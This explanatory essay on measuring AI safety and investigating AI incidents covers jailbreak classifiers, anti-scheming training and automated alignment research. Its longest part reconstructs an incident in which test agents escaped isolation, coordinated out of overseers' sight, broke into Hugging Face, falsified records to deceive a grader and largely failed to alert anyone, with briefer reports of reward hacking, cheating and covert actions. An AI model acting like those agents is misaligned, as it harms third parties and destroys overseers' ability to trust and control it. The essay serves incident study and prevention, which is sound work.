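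STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. It can show a company where it needs a safeguard, but not how often the safeguard works. Still, a systematic search seems better than none. According to Mylius, the developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but did not describe a structured method for identifying hazards.

### Several safeguards in series

Few safeguards catch everything, so engineers often use several in series, an approach called defence in depth. Harm then requires every safeguard to fail. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful actions and they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

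0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses are actions that all three miss for the same reason. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, each safeguard misses 1,000, including 100 that all three miss for the shared reason. The other 900 are among the remaining 9,900 actions, a miss rate of one in eleven. If these misses are independent, about 7 actions (9,900/11³) get past all three safeguards. The total is about 107 out of 10,000, or 1.1%, more than ten times the rate for independent safeguards.

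| Number of safeguards | Share that gets through if all failures are independent | Share that gets through with the common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With the shared blind spot, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop only about 7 of the 107 actions. A fourth safeguard that also missed 10% but failed independently of the others would stop about 96. Adding a different kind of check can therefore help much more than duplicating an existing one.

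Even with common-cause failures, three safeguards let through only about a ninth as many harmful actions as one would. Engineers could measure how many misses the safeguards share by running all of them on the same set of known harmful actions, without stopping at the first alarm. This test would measure only the blind spots represented in the set.

### The surgical checklist

In surgery, a simple safeguard had very different results in two studies. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied hospitals in eight cities around the world. The hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

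The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications in hospital fell from 11% to 7%. These are relative reductions of about 47% and 36%. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. The staff also knew that researchers were watching and may have taken more care because of it.

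*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals across the province in the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

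The checklist may still have modestly reduced deaths in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A reduction of nearly half, like the one in the first study, was very unlikely there.

Patients in Ontario had a lower death rate to begin with, so a checklist may have had less to prevent. How hospitals introduced it may also have mattered. A team can tick every box without having the conversation the checklist is meant to start, and a report that the hospital uses checklists won't show whether that conversation happened. The same is true of a confirmation screen that staff approve out of habit.

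Surgeons borrowed the idea of a checklist from aviation, whose safety record reflects both prevention and accident investigation. The two checklist studies suggest that adopting another industry's safeguard doesn't guarantee the same results.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The best measurements of an AI system in everyday use come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places.

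Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest improvement was at intersections, where injury-causing crashes between vehicles were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types studied was significantly more common with Waymo.

Waymo's own researchers produced this comparison, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, published an outside one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, during which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes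 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes to count, because companies must report some bumps that ordinary drivers would ignore, and drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, they judged that people would probably have reported only 22%. Even if they had overlooked as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% below the human one.

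The choice of baseline has a larger effect in some cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash rate 35% below the human one, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so they need not match. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. That may be fairer, because busy districts are often more dangerous, but it can make the human baseline much higher. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one, though this was based on relatively few miles.

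Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in new cars with modern safety equipment, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

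The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in the federal records. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but includes some crashes that better automated driving might not have prevented.

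These results apply mainly to ordinary city streets. The human baseline excludes freeways, so outperforming it is weak evidence of safety at high speed. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so there, at least, the company acted before the hazard had led to a reported crash.

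Waymo may also be unusual among driverless-car companies. It voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others because they don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files federal crash reports. But a company could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash often.

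The comparison between Waymo and human drivers shows that a company can build an AI system for a complicated, fast-moving environment and keep its rate of harmful failures well below that of the people it replaces. It can't separate the effect of Waymo's testing from the effects of its sensors, its choice of routes, or the absence of drunk driving.

### Filters against dangerous requests

Users cause some failures on purpose. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help that its developer has tried to prevent. AI companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field, such as how to make chemical weapons.

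*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence by Anthropic in which classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer, and can stop the answer while the model is still writing it. The researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, used another model to generate examples, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

In a test on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, adding the classifiers to the model cut the share that got through from 86% to less than 5%, a relative drop of more than 94%. With the classifiers, the system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing.

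The researchers also invited 405 people to try to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten harmful questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although some people did extract harmful information.

These two results came from different systems. People attacked an early version that was much stricter and refused far more harmless requests than the later one. The later version was practical to use, but its 95% figure came from automated tests. The results therefore don't show that a practical version of the classifiers would have withstood the same 3,000 hours of attacks.

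One report in the early test initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged it, and the researchers traced the problem to an error in how they had set up the system. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error, because a safeguard's effect depends on how the rest of the system handles its warnings.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the earlier design and developed new versions. Their main change was to judge each answer together with the request that produced it. They then added a first check that uses little compute and covers all traffic, and sent only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. They recorded how often human testers found a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

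| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| With a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the first two versions had been equally weak, the second would still have had two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The third test used different questions and payments, so it isn't an exact repeat of the others. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Testers found four for the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the second version, after 100 hours.

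The final version adds a check that takes very little computing and uses the model's own internal calculations. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges and needed about a fortieth of the computing of the version that first judged requests and answers together. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with as many as one such success per roughly 570 hours of similar effort.

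Real attackers may differ from the testers in skill, patience or tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute first check, but experts outside the programme found some after substantial effort. The failure rate depends on both the safeguard and the people trying to defeat it, and either can change.

Anthropic developed these classifiers and published both evaluations. It had an incentive to report good results, but it also paid outsiders to find failures and published some of those they found. An independent team could provide stronger evidence by choosing its own attacks and publishing the results, good or bad.

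### Training models not to scheme

A model may also cause trouble without being asked to, for example by scheming. Scheming means pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend while hiding it from people. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attempt to reduce scheming.

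Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task, including in many situations unlike those in the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both cases.

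The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. The researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a trained model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If its overall rate of covert action in testing is 0.4%, the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise must be 2%. If nothing in ordinary work looks like a test, the rate there would also be 2%, five times what the developer measured. If the rate before training was 13% in both settings, training would have reduced covert actions in ordinary work by 85%, rather than the 97% measured in tests. That would still be a large effect, but nobody knows the true figures for a real model.

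The researchers designed their tests to provoke covert actions, so 13% is not an estimate of how often o3 deceived ordinary users. Even if the training removed the same proportion of failures everywhere, the number of deceptions it prevented would depend on how often situations like those in the tests arise in real work.

The remaining 0.4% is also hard to interpret. If these cases were random lapses, a second check would probably catch many of them. If they occurred where the model had learned to hide its behaviour better, they would be the most dangerous ones, and the falling average would be misleading. The researchers found that some misbehaviour remained after further training, so the method was not enough on its own.

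### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The most recent experiment used AI agents to develop the preventive measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten ways models fail to behave as people want. The ten included deception, reward hacking, invented claims, and sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with a user.

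For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods for training a small model, and trained it with each one for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results so that the agents never saw the test questions. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

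The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model told the truth in 60% of cases before training and 76% afterwards, the training closed 16 of the 40 missing points, for a score of 40%. The failure rate fell from 40% to 24%, so in this example the score is also the share of failures that the training removed. The agents had to improve on three to five tests for each failure. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third scored zero.

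For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had not been working towards. The methods the researchers selected also helped with models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model to provoke such behaviour.

When the agents in the experiment worked towards only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to behaviour elsewhere. Using several different tests made broader improvement more likely, but conversations with an automated auditor still differ from work for real users.

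The improvements weren't always large. In additional experiments on sycophancy, two runs with the full arrangement closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The best scores are also likely to be somewhat too high, because the agents typically tried about 150 methods and the highest score was probably due partly to luck.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea each time. But the people had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents could try repeatedly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what prevention costs than of who is the better researcher. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

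In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% in a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The agent had used Petri to choose its training data, so the 65% is a less independent measure than the smaller models' results. It also covers only these ten failures, not everything Anthropic's training is meant to prevent.

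Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers in this trial rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, or made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. These checks can't catch side effects that nobody has a test for.

The agents doing the preventive work sometimes cheated too. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported as best. But they could count only the cheating that their monitoring detected, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might make prevention look more successful than it was.

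All ten failures were already well known, and researchers had built tests for them. For a new or very rare failure, the agents would have nothing to measure their progress against. Chen and colleagues suggest turning records of a newly discovered failure into a test that agents can work on. Somebody would have to notice the failure and work out what happened before this kind of prevention could begin.

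### Falling rates and rising totals

A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, as Waymo's figures show. The table uses Waymo's latest figures and an earlier edition to estimate the number of crashes, multiplying the crash rates by the miles driven.

| | Up to December 2025 | Up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | 170.7 million | 271.3 million |
| **Injury crashes per million miles** | 0.71 | 0.67 |
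| **Estimated total of injury crashes** | 121 | 182 |
| **Estimated total for human drivers over the same distance** | 666 | 1,023 |

Waymo's running total of injury crashes rose by about 60, or half, between the earlier and later editions. Human drivers would have had about 360 injury crashes over the extra distance. A few of Waymo's 60 may be older crashes in Atlanta, which the earlier edition left out.

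The driverless cars prevented about 300 injury crashes if their passengers would otherwise have driven or taken an ordinary taxi, but added about 60 if the passengers would otherwise have stayed at home.

The same arithmetic applies to other AI systems. If a company makes its agent fail 90% less often and customers then give it twenty times as much work, perhaps because it is more reliable, the number of failures doubles. Without the improvement, the same work would have produced twenty times the original number of failures. The number of AI incidents can therefore grow even when prevention is effective, and nobody can tell whether it is effective from a list of incidents without knowing how much people used the systems.

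The failure rate per task may be the more useful figure for minor failures, because each extra task also brings a benefit. But when even one failure would be intolerable, the total number of failures matters more. With a million tasks a day and a one-in-a-billion chance of such a failure per task, the chance of at least one in a year is 31% if failures are independent. If the rate per task then fell by 90% but use grew twentyfold, that chance would rise to 52%. To keep it from rising with that growth, the company would have to reduce the rate by at least 95%, or limit how many tasks could cause such a failure.

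## How an AI incident is investigated

When an AI system fails in a new way, investigators have to preserve the evidence, reconstruct the order of events, identify the conditions that contributed and test which of them mattered. They then recommend changes, and somebody has to check that the changes work. Some of this is easier with AI than after a plane crash, because investigators can often run the same system again, but an AI agent may have tampered with the evidence.

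### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got past these restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took private code and data.

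About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained for internal research, partly to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published another account of the incident the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

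### Evidence that disappears or changes

Some of the best evidence exists only while an AI system is running, such as the exact text in the model's input when it acted. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore advises investigators to begin with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. Logs and stored documents last longer, but people and programs keep changing them. The developer may even replace the model with a new version without telling anyone.

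At the dental practice, a receptionist who discovers the wrong cancellations should save a copy of the calendar, the agent's log and the wording of her instruction before she restores the calendar. Otherwise, she will erase the calendar data the agent used when it confused the two dentists.

The Hugging Face investigators had to work with records that many agents had tried to falsify because the agents expected an automated grader to read them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did. These entries were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could have missed better forgeries. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts either concern different records or disagree.

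When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator powers over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any agent had succeeded in changing a message, but they could not rule it out. They also estimated that resets of the agents' computers had erased records of 3% to 4% of the activity they wanted to study.

### What investigators can conclude with different access

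Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data, altered a document that the assistant consults, or given it a hidden instruction. The model's developer, the firm and a regulator each have access to different evidence, so they can test different explanations.

| | Full access (the developer) | Partial access (the firm) | Outside access (the regulator) |
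|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | The model, its training data and its logs | Logs, instructions, consulted documents and the assistant's actions | What went in, what came out and when |
| **Possible tests** | Trace behaviour to training data, or compare versions of the model | Repeat the parts of the process that the firm controls | Question the model, or study an imitation of it |
| **Likely conclusion** | A detailed account of the cause | A probable cause, with gaps | A description of the behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

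The dental practice can establish that the receptionist gave no first name and that the agent cancelled the wrong appointments, but it lacks the access needed to find out what in the model's training led the agent to guess instead of asking.

In practice, investigators often have only partial access, such as to the model but not its training data. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI could examine every change it had made, but according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, it concluded only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

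According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records without knowing which model was behind them. AI companies' safeguards also hindered the investigation because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

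The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's records showed that an intruder had used those credentials, and they also contained the address of an OpenAI system. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

### Reconstructing the order of events

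Investigators need to know the order of events because a cause must come before its effect. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied gave the approximate start and end of each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, and estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took the same amount of time.

To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Errors were largest where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a run. The estimates were accurate enough to show hundreds of agents turning to Hugging Face after one of them posted a working method of attack, but they could not always show which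 agent had discovered something first.

How far back investigators look also affects which causes they find. Wijk and colleagues could study events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account goes back to the spring, when agents began behaving similarly during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service. |
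| 26 May | Agents gain internet access through that service. Around this time an OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet use. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the shared service fail. Staff find evidence that someone has gained administrator control of it. |
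| 6–7 July | OpenAI blocks the known routes, replaces the service and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. |

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of these early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

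Cook's warning about hindsight applies to the events of May, when a few odd messages could have meant many things. It is a weaker defence for July, because by 5 July the staff had evidence of a serious breach. They responded, but agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the replacement service started. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about but had not changed what made the agents look for one.

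The missed signs in May might also have helped cause the later attack. The research model was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board in July.

### Why there is rarely one root cause

Engineers can show how several conditions combined by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the harm and works backwards. Where the diagram has an "and", every condition below it must hold. Where it has an "or", one is enough. For the dental practice, the tree might look like this:

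- **Patients receive the wrong cancellations**, which requires that
  - the agent drafts them, because
    - two dentists are called Shah, *and*
    - the instruction gives no first name, *and*
    - the agent guesses instead of asking;
  - *and* nobody stops them, because
    - the practice has no approval rule, *and*
    - the receptionist doesn't notice, because she is on the telephone *or* because she has stopped checking.

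The harm required five conditions: the shared name, the vague instruction, the guess, the missing rule and the receptionist's failure to notice. Removing any one would have prevented it. Calling one of them "the root cause" is therefore partly a decision about who should change something. The company that sells the agent might blame the vague instruction, while the practice might blame the guess.

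A fault tree works well for distinct events, such as a valve sticking or an agent guessing. It is less useful for explaining people's decisions, because an analyst can write "the staff do not stop the test" in a box without explaining why they didn't.

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), examines such decisions more fully. Like STPA, her method for finding hazards in advance, it starts from a limit the system should have enforced and a map of who or what controlled each part. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or pressure to finish.

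An investigator applying CAST to the events of 27 June would need to find out what the on-call staff thought the agents were doing, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been. OpenAI's account covers only part of this. Its responders had traced the activity to a message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the board's significance. OpenAI adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. At Davis-Besse, too, someone had understood the danger, but the people who could act on it did not find out in time.

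OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing. Its agreement with METR did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were. As a result, the published accounts explain the agents' decisions in much more detail than those of OpenAI's staff.

CAST has drawbacks too. It takes time, it doesn't produce probabilities, and analysts have to judge how far up an organisation to investigate. For a narrow technical fault, a fault tree may be enough.

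### Causes in the model, the setting and the decision

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a checklist for investigating AI agents, based on methods that investigators use for human error in aviation and other industries. The checklist covers system factors, which are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next; contextual factors, which belong to a particular task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

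| | What to examine | Examples from the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | Training had encouraged persistence and had sometimes rewarded cheating |
| **Contextual factors** | The task, the tools and the available information | Some tasks were impossible, and the agents could all reach the same internal service |
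| **Cognitive errors** | Observation, understanding, decisions and actions | The agents wrongly expected a grader to read their records |

Investigators can test these possibilities with activity logs, information about the agent's tools, and either documents about the system or access to it. Sorting causes this way also helps them see who could address each one. A developer can alter the training, while a customer may only be able to restrict the tools.

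The categories overlap, however, and "cognitive error" is an awkward name for some of what happened. Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. An investigator can still record this as a failure in decision-making, but better information would not have corrected it.

### Testing explanations by running the system again

Investigators can often test an explanation by repeating the agent's task with one condition changed. Models usually act somewhat differently on each run, so a single repetition is weak evidence, and rare misbehaviour may take hundreds of runs to appear.

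Comparing two conditions requires more runs. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs when its task is impossible, and in 2 of 1,000 when the task is solvable but otherwise similar. If impossibility made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the investigator would have reasonable evidence that impossible tasks contribute to the misbehavior.

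Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it deprived the investigators of one of the main advantages of studying AI. Even if they had had the model, replaying one agent would have left out the influence of hundreds of others. Repeating the whole incident would require many agents and a safe imitation of Hugging Face.

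OpenAI tested ExploitGym under different conditions. When it used the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But the instructions and software changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, and OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

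Investigators can also use existing records to make comparisons. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Unsolved tasks may differ from solved ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour.

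The evidence about persistence is somewhat stronger. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI set the limits on reasoning itself, which makes the comparison more like an experiment.

### Searching the model's training

OpenAI also searched records of earlier training, including the reasoning that models write down before acting. In a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their surroundings that they were not supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, became much more common.

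In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. The automatic grader rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Such records show that bad behaviour increased and that training sometimes rewarded it, but not how much each training example contributed to it. An investigator with full access can estimate this with influence functions, which are mathematical methods for judging how a model's output would change if a given example counted for more or less in training. The estimates help narrow the search for the examples responsible, but they don't directly test whether an example caused the behaviour.

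A direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. If the behaviour disappears, those examples probably helped cause it. Since training also involves chance, investigators would ideally train several models with the examples and several without. This could be extremely expensive for a large model, and a smaller, cheaper one might not behave the same way. Without the examples, the model could also lose a trait the developer wants, such as persistence on difficult tasks.

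### What the agents were trying to do

To investigate an AI agent's motive, an investigator can study the reasons it wrote down and what it did next. Early reports gave a simple motive for the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

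Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the grader would inspect their records and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's tests had no such check, and the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers they already had.

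To compare the motives, the investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Most of the agents seem to have had both motives, so the disagreement with OpenAI is about which one mattered more.

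The difference matters for prevention because agents that already had answers could still have reason to seek information about the grader, and moving the answers would not have changed that. If the agents had been seeking only answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping the answers out of reach.

A model's written reasoning can leave out reasons that affected its actions, so it is an imperfect guide to motive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide undesirable behaviour. OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, which makes this less of a concern here. The agents were often explicit in their reasoning. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found only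 three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

### Recommending changes and checking them

OpenAI's planned changes address several of the contributing conditions. It is isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring models' written reasoning during more of its training and testing. It is also changing how it trains models and deciding in advance who may stop a test. After a serious alarm, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

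OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is a useful minimum test, but people who already know about an incident can design a monitor to recognise it, so performance on later incidents is better evidence. Investigators should also test the monitor against agents that use other routes or try to hide, and count false alarms, since staff may stop responding if there are too many.

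OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is relevant to its customers, but OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off in tests meant to measure what the models could do. It needs other safeguards to contain a model during such tests.

The dental practice can check its repair on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent used to choose the wrong Dr Shah 10% of the time, and the company changes it to ask for a first name. Staff could repeat the ambiguous instruction in a copy of the calendar. Thirty correct runs in a row would happen about 4% of the time if the repair had done nothing, and about 21% of the time if it had halved the error rate. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an error would be good evidence that the error rate for that instruction is below 1%. Staff would still need to try two patients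 with the same name, or a dentist who works at two branches, to find out whether the company had fixed the underlying problem.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Shortly before METR began its investigation, it called for AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to establish what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and use had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

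OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, and the other six closely matched questions on METR's July list.

The investigation did not cover three other subjects on that list:

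- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it.

The effects of training are important for preventing another incident. OpenAI addressed them in its own report, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and were not there to check its claims.

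The investigators, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 80 transcripts at first and then about 285, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set that covered just over 90%. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their records. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

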